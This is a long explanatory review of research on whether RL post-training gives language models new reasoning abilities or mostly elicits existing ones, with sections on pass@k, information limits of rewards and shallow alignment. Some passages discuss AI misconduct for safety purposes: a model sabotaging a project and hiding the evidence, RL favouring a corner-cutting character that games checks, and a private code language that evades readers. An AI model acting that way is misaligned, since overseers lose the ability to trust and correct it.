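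Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for this division inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into a limited set of recurring features, to sort the sentences of a reasoning model's chain of thought into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model toward that kind of step when added to its internal activity.

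The base model then solved problems with steering wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. The reasoning model's internal state determined the category, and the vector for that category was applied to the base model. For four RL-trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, it closed about 11%. Choosing categories at random reduced the share of the gap closed for two of the RL-trained models from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so the choice of category mattered.

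This fits the claim that RL mostly teaches timing, but the vectors may also contain some of what RL taught, because Venhoff and colleagues trained them to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. On harder mathematics, the method closed only 49% to 60% of the gap for the 7B and 32B models. The researchers also acknowledge that the poor results for distilled models could be due to a weakness in their vectors.

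The finding may not extend to finished reasoning models, whose developers usually combine RL with SFT. For QwQ-32B, which was trained with both, the method closed only about 20% of the gap.

### Objections to the pass@k evidence

**Some correct answers could be lucky guesses.** AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that looked easy to guess, they found that it had one for five of six problems, excluding an ambiguous case. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

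It is hard to judge whether reasoning is valid, however. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues give as examples of correct responses reaches the right answer, 73, only because two mistakes cancel. The solution adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later gives the sum of 437 and 468 as 805 instead of 905.

A language model gives almost any text some probability, so with enough attempts even a very poor model would solve everything. On the website for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the researchers reply that the size of the probability matters, because RL might find a solution that appears once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts but is unlikely to find one that appears once in ten billion. They also re-examined four AIME problems that another team's model had solved only after RL. The starting model solved three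 within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. Still, someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of 5,120 attempts is correct, so the RL-trained model is far more useful in practice.

**Problems seen in pretraining.** A base model that had read a benchmark's solutions might recall one in some of its 256 attempts, which would make it seem better at reasoning than it is. Morris and colleagues raised this possibility for Qwen models in particular. Qwen3-4B-Base's AIME scores are some indirect evidence against it. The model scored 8.9% on problems from 2022 and 2023 and 11.2% on those from 2024 and 2025, although the older problems had had longer to spread online. This evidence is inconclusive because differences in difficulty between years could hide an effect of memorization.

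All the RL-trained models in Venhoff and colleagues' study started from Qwen2.5, and both of Kim and colleagues' models were Qwen models. There is less evidence from other model families, but it points the same way. Yue and colleagues found crossing curves for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues recovered 86.5% of the gain from RL in Llama-3.2-3B by using tokens from the RL model, but tested this only on MATH500.

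In some comparisons, the "base" model had already been trained on the reasoning of an RL-trained model. DeepCoder-14B, one of the coding models, started from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, as did the model that solved the four disputed AIME problems. Such a result can show that a later round of RL added little, but it can't show that the ability came from human text, because it may have come from the earlier RL. The main mathematics experiments avoid this problem by starting from pretrained models.

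**Scale.** Yue and colleagues wanted to compare DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model, but generating enough long answers was too slow. They instead tested the nearest substitute, Magistral Medium, which Mistral trained from an earlier model using only RL and which performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1. On a single attempt, Magistral Medium solved about seven more problems than its starting model on AIME 2024 and eight more on AIME 2025, and the gap narrowed as both models were given more attempts. In their conference talk, Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community, and other teams have since reported new abilities after longer training. No equivalent test of a 2026 frontier model is publicly known. Outsiders could not easily run one because they would need thousands of samples from both the finished model and its base model, which the developer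 may never release.

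## Does longer or better-targeted training add new abilities?

Longer or better-targeted RL can enable a model to solve problems that its starting model failed to solve in hundreds or thousands of attempts. The trained model usually does this by performing familiar steps more reliably or combining them, and it often loses the ability to solve other problems.

### Prolonged training

Many of the training runs behind the pass@k results lasted only a few hundred steps. Yue and colleagues, who saw pass@256 fall during training, left open whether a model trained with much more RL would eventually outperform the base model. In 2025, a team at NVIDIA argued that it could. They reported that a model trained with their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), solved some problems that the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

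*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours, roughly a ninth of the GPU-hours for the RL stage of the far larger DeepSeek-R1.

The main obstacle was entropy collapse, in which a model's answers become so alike that GRPO has little to compare. The team sampled at a high temperature, let the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster, and skipped problems that the model always or never solved. They also used a KL penalty so weak (β = 0.0001) that one point of reward offsets 10,000 nats of KL divergence, but they still found it helped keep answers varied.

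Whenever progress stalled or validation scores fell, they replaced the reference policy with the current model and restarted the optimizer. When they extended the first run without a reset, performance on programming problems dropped sharply. As in Deng and colleagues' method, the resets also kept the penalty from limiting how far the model could move in total from the original.

Average scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning the requested answer format. The starting model put its answers in a LaTeX box instead of the requested tags, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. In harder categories, such as games and abstract patterns, the trained model often made little progress. The team attributes this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

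*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with ProRL, compares the coverage of ProRL's released models with that of their starting model. Coverage here means pass@k with many attempts, up to 16,384 per problem.

On three puzzle tasks, including the planning puzzle BoxNet, ProRL had higher coverage than the starting model even at the largest number of attempts. On nine other tasks, both models solved every problem when given enough attempts. In one of these, a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On other tasks, ProRL ended with lower coverage than the starting model. When counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

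Across all the benchmarks, every RL-trained model lost more problems than it gained:

| RL-trained model | Solved before and after RL | Solved only after | Solved only before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| OLMo 2 1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 |

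Chance accounts for some of this turnover. If two models each solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, a test that gives each model 8,192 attempts will show the problem as gained 23% of the time and as lost 23% of the time. But chance would not make losses exceed gains in every row.

The 48 problems gained by ProRL's second version, 39 of them outside mathematics, are therefore real but limited evidence that training added new abilities. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before this training.

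### A new ability or a more reliable old one?

A model may be able to produce each step of a solution and still have no realistic chance of producing them all in one attempt. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps, and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. If RL raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes the task about 36% of the time.

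This change requires a KL divergence of at least 2 nats per step, or about 40 nats for the whole solution. Over a 10,000-token chain of thought, that averages 0.004 nats per token. An update that looks negligible per token can therefore take a model from almost never completing a task to often completing it.

RL could not learn this from the 20-step task itself, because no attempt would earn a reward. It would need shorter tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether practice on single steps carries over to longer problems. They used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations in four symbolic systems, including a Rubik's Cube and a simplified Enigma cipher machine. The test problems chained two to five operations.

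Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight afterward, with an average success rate of about 60%. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps predicted success on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Llama and Gemma models also got noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered.

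Wang and colleagues call this a new ability, but 128 failures are weak evidence that the model lacked the ability before training. In their example, a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time before training and 70% afterward, which raises its overall success rate from 0.24% to 17%. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model would have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once. In the 20-step example, however, no feasible number of attempts would reveal the ability.

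Whether the 20-step result is a new ability or old steps made reliable is partly a matter of definition, but the two descriptions suggest different safety tests. If RL made old steps reliable, an evaluator can measure how often an earlier model completes each step of a dangerous task, then estimate what would happen if those rates rose. A human or another model may also still recognize the individual steps in the chain of thought. If the whole task counts as a new ability, an earlier model's failure at it, even over thousands of attempts, doesn't show that a later model can't do it.

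The same arithmetic could apply to misconduct. Sabotaging a project and hiding the evidence might take 20 steps, and a model that was willing and able to take each one only 10% of the time would almost never finish. Training that made the model more persistent at long tasks in general might make it finish more often, but none of these experiments tested that.

AI systems proved long-open mathematical results in 2026, so they can produce complete arguments that were not in any human text. It is unclear how much of this ability came from RL, because the labs have not published base-model results on the same problems with the same computing budget and proof checker. A new proof can also consist of known steps that the models had already learned from mathematicians' writing in pretraining.

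### Combining steps and finding rare ones

In some experiments, training does more than make existing steps more reliable. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, researchers trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time. It then had to reduce a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit on the harder problems, so the model had to find shortcuts.

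Suppose one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a". The model can reduce "bae" to "a" in two steps, or learn to combine them into one. The pretraining data contained no such combined steps. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the pretrained model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the RL-trained model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Combined steps started to become common only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single-rule steps at around 12,500, so a short run would have missed most of the change.

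The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so an invalid shortcut could also have earned it. GRPO still kept invalid steps rare. A model trained to imitate its own successful attempts produced many more invalid steps, because it copied every step that appeared in a success. GRPO also compared successes with failures on the same problem, and made patterns that were more common in the failures less likely.

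The same approach worked with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After SFT on single steps, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit its token limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also correctly applied one kind of shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required. These results are evidence against a strict version of the elicitation theory, though the researchers designed both tasks to require combining steps.

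The evidence from chess is less clear-cut. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before moving, and trained them by RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

If RL only sharpened the model's preferences, as power sampling does, a single exponent should convert the old move probabilities into the new ones. A single exponent fit only moderately well, because the effect differed between positions. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but also more often strengthened an incorrect move that the model already preferred.

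A model that gives a move a probability just under 5%, say 4%, will still choose it at least once in 16 attempts almost half the time. Consistent with this, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL for the larger models while pass@1 rose. The models also learned to consider more alternatives without looking further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations longer than five moves.

### Targeting problems at the edge of ability

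The problems that would extend a model's range are often those on which every attempt fails, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to solve this with three rounds of targeted training. Each round had three stages:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, which shows which problems it barely solves and which it never solves.
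2. SFT teaches it 20 to 43 solutions, written by a teacher model, to problems near that boundary.
3. GRPO trains it on a range of problems that includes hard ones but still gives it some successes to learn from.

Average pass@256 across five models and three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 problem-and-model pairs that the starting models had failed in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The counts imply that 38 previously solvable pairs became unsolvable.

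The teacher's solutions make this weak evidence about RL alone. A few dozen examples can introduce a method that RL then strengthens, so the new reasoning may have come from the teacher. The comparison run, which used ordinary RLVR, also performed poorly. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score from 17.7% to only 24%, while Yue and colleagues' run took the same base model to 76%. Formatting or length limits may have lowered some starting scores, since even DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model, solved only 15% of MATH500 with one attempt per problem.

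Cai and colleagues change what the model trains on. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, look instead at how coverage could first shrink and later grow within a single run. Let $\pi(v)$ be the probability of choosing option $v$, $A(v)$ its advantage and $\eta$ the learning rate. They show that the expected change in the option's score, from which the model computes its probability, is

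$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v]=\eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))A(v)-\sum_{u\ne v}\pi(u)A(u)\Big]$$

The factor $\pi(v)$ in front keeps a rare option's probability from changing much at first, however good the option is. In Yao and colleagues' toy example, a model chooses among a common option that earns some reward, a rare one that earns more, and a common one that earns nothing. Early training shifts probability from the worthless option to the common good one. Once the worthless option has almost disappeared, the choice is mostly between the other two. The better option then gets a positive advantage whenever it appears, and gradually gains most of the probability.

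A pass-or-fail reward gives two correct answers to the same problem the same score, so this second stage can't begin in quite that way. It could begin if the model were choosing between methods, with a common one that gives a correct answer 60% of the time and a rare one that does so 95% of the time. The rare method would also have to remain likely enough after the first stage for the model to sample it.

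Yao and colleagues propose preserving a model's rare answers by learning only from answers with a negative advantage. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 14 of 30 problems within 256 attempts both before and after ordinary GRPO, but 20 after GRPO with only these negative updates. Single-attempt accuracy was similar under both methods, at 9.2% and 9.5%. This comparison is more direct evidence for changing the algorithm than for running ordinary GRPO longer.

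### When coverage narrows and when it grows

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base by GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. The model's coverage at 1,024 attempts fell on AIME 2024 but rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, where single-attempt accuracy had been only 3.8%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark. The same mathematics training moved coverage on AIME 2025 in opposite directions for Qwen and Google's Gemma 3.

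They explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. Training makes strategies that worked on the training problems more likely on similar new problems. That helps if the new problem needs one of those strategies, and hurts if it needs one that training has made less likely. Cheng and colleagues prove conditions for each outcome in a simplified model, in which an answer is correct whenever its strategy is valid. With 1,024 attempts, one case of the theorem works out as follows:

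- **Coverage falls by more than 10 points** if RL eliminates every valid strategy on at least 20% of the problems, and the starting model's success rate was 0.29% or less on at most 5% of them.
- **Coverage rises by more than 5 points** if the starting model's success rate was 0.024% or less on at least 20% of the problems, and the RL-trained model's is 0.29% or less on at most 5% of them.

RL affects coverage at 1,024 attempts mainly through problems with success rates around one in a thousand. Average accuracy reveals little about these problems. RL can widen or narrow coverage by changing the probabilities of strategies the model already had, so wider coverage doesn't prove that RL created a new strategy.

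Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16. On one programming question, for example, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the RL-trained model's answers used a faster binary search. The base model could still have up to about a 17% chance of using a strategy that didn't appear in its 16 answers, so many of these strategies were probably uncommon in the base model rather than absent from it.

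The source of the training examples matters too. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with SFT and, separately, with DAPO. With 256 attempts, coverage did not fall on any of six benchmarks after SFT, but after DAPO it fell on four and rose on two. On Minerva, DAPO scored 41% and SFT 36% with a single attempt, but with 256 attempts SFT scored 67% and DAPO 55%.

Coverage is more likely to grow when pretraining has supplied the parts of a solution in a usable form. In the string-rewriting experiment, the model developed combined steps during RL only if its pretraining data contained reductions one after another. The same proportion of reductions scattered among other steps was not enough. Among Shen and colleagues' chess models, those pretrained on more data improved faster during RL.

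RL may stall when a model lacks the necessary knowledge. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), researchers used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on chess puzzles, and both stopped improving. The researchers then trained the models on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 and repeated the RL. The models wrote fuller analyses but plateaued at similar levels, and Llama did worse than before. The researchers suspect the models learned too little about chess in pretraining for RL to build on.

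## How much can a model learn from outcome rewards?

A pass-or-fail reward gives a model at most one bit of information per attempt on average. Ten million attempts therefore supply no more information than the text of a long novel. That is far too little to teach a model most of what people know, but more than enough to change what it does with the knowledge it already has. This limit therefore restricts how much knowledge a model can gain much more than it restricts how far its dispositions can move.

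### At most one bit per attempt

The information in an event depends on how surprising the event is. If its probability is $p$, it carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. When a model passes a check with probability $p$, the average information in the result is the binary entropy:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail reward provides the most information on average, 1 bit per attempt, when the model succeeds 50% of the time. At a 1% success rate, a success provides 6.6 bits but happens only once in 100 attempts, and each failure provides about 0.015 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

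Training turns that result into changes to billions of weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains why this step can't add information. Let $R$ be the rule, unknown to the model, that determines which responses pass. A simple RL update is $G=A\,S$, where $A$ is the advantage and $S$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make the response more probable. $S$ depends on the model and its response but not on the rule, so $R$ can affect the update only through $A$. It follows that

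$$I(G;R)\le H(A)$$

where $I(G;R)$ is the number of bits that the update reveals about the rule. The inequality is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on a signal can add information about its source.

The limit is often lower than one bit per attempt. Suppose a problem has one correct answer and GRPO samples eight responses. Responses with the same final answer get the same score, so the scores can only show which of up to eight different answers is correct, or that all are wrong. There are at most nine such outcomes, which limits the information to 3.2 bits for the group. *sft v rl* (2025) proves the corresponding limit for groups of any size. Repeated attempts at a problem also can't reveal more than its answer, which is about 10 bits for an AIME problem with its 1,000 possible answers.

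| Training | Most information the signal can carry | Size |
|---|---|---|
| RL, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each | 320,000 bits | 40 kilobytes |
| RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 5.3 million attempts | 5.3 million bits | 0.67 megabytes |
| RL, 10 million attempts | 10 million bits | 1.25 megabytes |
| Pretraining, 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each | 30 trillion bits | 3.75 terabytes |

The figure of 3 bits per token comes from an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can predict much of the next token from the context. Thinking Machines puts the remaining uncertainty nearer 1 bit. Even at 1 bit per token, pretraining would supply a million times as much information as the 10 million attempts.

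This limit assumes that the checker gives one pass-or-fail score per response, that training uses the score only to scale the update, and that the response contains no new information about what passes. The last assumption often fails for agents. A coding agent that runs the tests and reads the error messages learns something about what passes before it gets any reward. Thinking Machines also warns that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO and PPO. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict its observations could learn much more from each attempt.

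### Information for the computing spent

Ord is mainly concerned with how inefficiently RL uses compute. Early reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so their rewards supplied less than 0.0001 bits per token. Tasks that take a person hours can require a million tokens, which reduces the information to a millionth of a bit per token. Ord estimates that the move from pretraining to RL cut the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

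On difficult problems, outcome rewards compare even less favorably with showing the model the correct answer. A model that nearly always fails learns little from failing again, whereas the correct answer is most informative when the model would almost never have produced it.

| Chance that the model gets the answer right | Information from seeing the correct answer | Average information from a pass-or-fail score |
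|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing, a model improving from 1 in 100,000 to 50% uses most of that computing at success rates where RL is nearly useless. Developers therefore first use pretraining and SFT to get the success rate high enough for RL to work, then try to give the model problems that match its ability. Self-play in games such as Go does this matching automatically, because a player facing an equally good opponent wins about half the time.

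Ord notes that these are only upper limits, and that some bits are more valuable than others. Information about whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, unlike the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. His best guess is that RL gives a model depth in the tasks it trains on but little breadth. For example, DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. He expects fewer surprises like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4, which had abilities that their developers discovered only after release. His hypothesis is about abilities, though, and emergent misalignment shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior broadly.

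### How small an update can hold what RL teaches?

If rewards carry so little information, a small set of trainable parameters should be able to store it. Thinking Machines tested this prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers avoided Qwen models because Qwen's pretraining had included data chosen to improve mathematical ability.

The MATH run used the 320,000 attempts in the first row of the table above. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter had room for nearly 20 times the information in the rewards. The adapter matched full training on both datasets. On a larger and harder dataset, Qwen3-8B-Base learned at almost the same rate with adapters of every size tested as with full training. With either method,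 the model learned to backtrack and check its own work. With SFT, by contrast, small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

These results fit the information argument but don't confirm it, because small adapters also work when the reward is richer. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with one reward per response, one per reasoning step, or one per token. Richer rewards should have needed larger adapters, but rank 1 was enough in all three cases:

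| Reward | Accuracy with a rank-1 adapter | Accuracy with full training |
|---|---|---|
| One per response | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| One per reasoning step (best point in training) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| One per token, from a larger model | 42.7% | 42.0% |

The untrained model scored 37.5%. Gernitis concludes that the adapter's capacity doesn't limit learning, and that RL only slightly adjusts a model that already has the skill. But each run had only 1,600 responses, so even the per-token reward may not have used all of the smallest adapter's capacity. With a reward for each reasoning step, the models learned to write more and more steps until they stopped giving answers, and their accuracy fell to zero.

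One direct way to measure how much RL changes a model is to compress the change. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, first trained Qwen3.5-4B by ordinary RL on about 100,000 attempts in each of four subjects, including programming and database queries. For each subject, they then trained a second copy to imitate the RL-trained model while changing only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. Each update took up about 9,000 bits, just over a kilobyte, yet the compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the RL-trained models' accuracy. The original model already had some of that accuracy before RL, so the compressed models kept a smaller share of the improvement. Imitation also gave the second copy feedback on every token, so the experiment measures how compactly the result can be stored rather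 than how much information the rewards delivered.

Even a one-kilobyte update is large compared with TinyLoRA's, which consists of 13 trained parameters totaling 26 bytes. Both updates work only in combination with the billions of weights they modify.

### Counting bits of selection

Some researchers compare pretraining with RL by measuring how much each stage narrows down what a model writes. A stage that raises the probability of success from $p$ to $q$ contributes $\log_2(q/p)$ bits of selection. Suppose random text would solve a problem once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, the base model solves it 0.1% of the time, and the RL-trained model solves it 90% of the time. Pretraining then contributes 322 bits and RL about 10. Pretraining accounts for 97% of the selection, even though RL turned a model that nearly always fails into one that nearly always succeeds.

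RL's 10 bits are roughly the KL divergence, 6.9 nats, between the base model and the nearest policy that always succeeds.

The proportions contributed by pretraining and RL depend heavily on the example. If we start from random text, pretraining gets credit for spelling and grammar, and a longer answer would raise pretraining's total without making the model more capable. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, RL raised the success rate from 1 in 10²⁰ to 36%, contributing 65 bits. RL does not have to supply these bits separately for each problem, because one better habit, such as checking intermediate results, can raise the success rate on thousands of problems.

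### Why so few bits can have a large effect

*sft v rl* collects several objections that researchers made to the one-bit limit. Rishabh Agarwal argued that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. He is right about a single success, since the rare one carries 19.9 bits and the common one 3.3. But finding the rare one takes about a million attempts, which together supply only about 21 bits. Ahmad Beirami compared this with SFT, where an expert can give the model the rare solution, with its 19.9 bits, at once. The limit on RL therefore doesn't apply to what a reasoning model learned from a teacher's solutions before or between rounds of RL.

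Susan Zhang objected that one bit per attempt is a design choice. Scoring every token of a 10,000-token response as right or wrong could supply up to 10,000 bits. Written feedback can also carry more information than a score. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of telling a learner who guesses coin tosses that the coin seems to favor tails, instead of only that the last guess was wrong. Ord accepts that graded scores raise the maximum information per attempt but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from each score.

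Dimitris Papailiopoulos pointed out that a single reward produces an update with a huge number of components. *sft v rl* replies that multiplying a long vector by one number adds no information about the correct answer. That is true, but it doesn't limit how much the model changes. The reward adjusts the probability of every token in the response, including the tokens that set its tone and its attitude to the task. So even if RL supplies only 0.01% of the information in training, it could cause more than 0.01% of the change in the weights.

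A model can improve on a benchmark even when its rewards carry no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH500 with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

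Researchers disagree about the cause. GRPO's clipping may have strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code, or Qwen may have memorized the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can reinforce useful behavior that the model can already produce from cues in the prompt. Under each explanation, training changed the model's behavior a great deal even though the rewards carried no information about correctness. Training could similarly change a disposition that the reward neither favors nor penalizes, much as the database model described earlier settled on a single style.

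A small amount of information doesn't limit skill either. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of its games and no human examples. The rules take few bits to describe, and in principle they determine the outcome of every game, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from watching AlphaZero play. Any real learner has to work out the rules' consequences, and standard measures of information don't count what it learns by doing so. Proving theorems from axioms is similar. However, AlphaZero had an advantage over GRPO because it searched ahead at every move and learned from the search results.

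These objections don't explain why RL can noticeably improve a language model within ten steps, which pretraining essentially never does. A likely explanation is that the few bits in RL are all about success at the task, while most of the bits in text are about other things, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose. Learning to predict all of those things can obscure the information that matters for the task. This would explain why, in Kim and colleagues' experiment, RL helped the model a lot but imitating its own correct solutions barely helped, although with RL the model also learned from wrong answers. It would also explain why RL works only when pretraining has already brought the model close to success.

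But the targeting is only as good as the reward, as in the earlier example of a checker that also passed special-cased code.

### What does it cost to change a disposition?

If a model can already play 1,000 characters and plays each equally often, picking one takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits of information. Picking a character that appears in one response in a billion takes only about 30 bits. If each attempt's reward supplies at most one bit, ten million attempts could supply up to a million times the information needed to pick one of the thousand.

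New knowledge takes far more bits to learn. A random ten-digit phone number contains 33 bits, so 10 million bits could encode at most 300,000 such numbers. In practice, RL with a pass-or-fail reward would teach the model almost none of them, because the model would guess a given number correctly only once in ten billion attempts.

Changing a disposition takes little information because pretraining has already taught the model how a character with that disposition talks, plans and acts, which takes much more. System prompts work for the same reason. At 3 bits per token, a 30-token description of a character contains about 90 bits, and it can change a model's conduct for a whole conversation.

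RL won't necessarily change a disposition just because it could. Suppose one of the 1,000 characters cuts corners and passes 60% of the time, while the others pass 50%. If RL reweights the responses to each problem separately, the corner-cutter's share of the successes is only 1.2 in 1,000, so its share of the model's responses hardly changes. Now suppose that training can change only how often the model plays each character, not how well each character does. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, the 10-percentage-point advantage multiplies the corner-cutter's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The best policy would then play that character about 96% of the time.

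Real training probably falls between these extremes, because all the problems share the same weights but a model can learn to solve them without changing character. The information bound is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which is closer to real training.

The bound is more reassuring about dispositions that people never wrote about. A detailed system of values with no basis in the training text would take many bits to specify, and a model that never acted on it would give RL nothing to reinforce. But this applies only when the reward has to specify the details, which it doesn't in Shah's example of a private language of thought. Assigning an arbitrary code word to each of 50,000 concepts takes about 780,000 bits, which 10 million attempts could in principle supply. RL wouldn't need to supply even that, because any code the model drifted into would be rewarded as long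 as it still led to correct answers.

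## Is post-training only a surface layer, and does that hold for reasoning models?

Post-training can turn a base model into a capable assistant with very few examples, and in the assistants that researchers have examined, safety training mostly affected the first few words of a response. Some researchers argue that post-training is also shallow in reasoning models, because about 1,000 worked solutions can teach a suitable model to reason at length. But many of those solutions came from other reasoning models. If assistant training is shallow, a small amount of later training can remove it, so safety findings about assistants are less likely to hold after that training.

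### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, which here means turning a base model into a helpful assistant, only teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

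"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens, and used no RL. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 of the responses themselves. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the resulting model, LIMA, at least as good as GPT-4 43% of the time and at least as good as DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

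LIMA learned to be helpful more reliably than it learned to refuse. Only 13 of its training prompts were toxic or malicious. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) tested base models without changing their weights. Its method, URIAL, puts a set of instructions and three example exchanges before the user's question. With this prompt, base models matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained with SFT, and Llama-2-70B-chat, which was trained with SFT and RLHF.

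Lin and colleagues compared the 7B Llama 2 chat model with its base model, token by token. At 77.7% of positions, the chat model's token was also the base model's first choice, and at 92.2% it was among the base model's top three. The two models differed less later in a response. Most of the tokens that changed were what they call stylistic, such as greetings, transitions and safety disclaimers.

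However, that category includes "cannot" and "sorry", and the choice between opening with "Sorry" or "Sure" when asked for a phishing email is more than stylistic.

### Safety in the first few tokens

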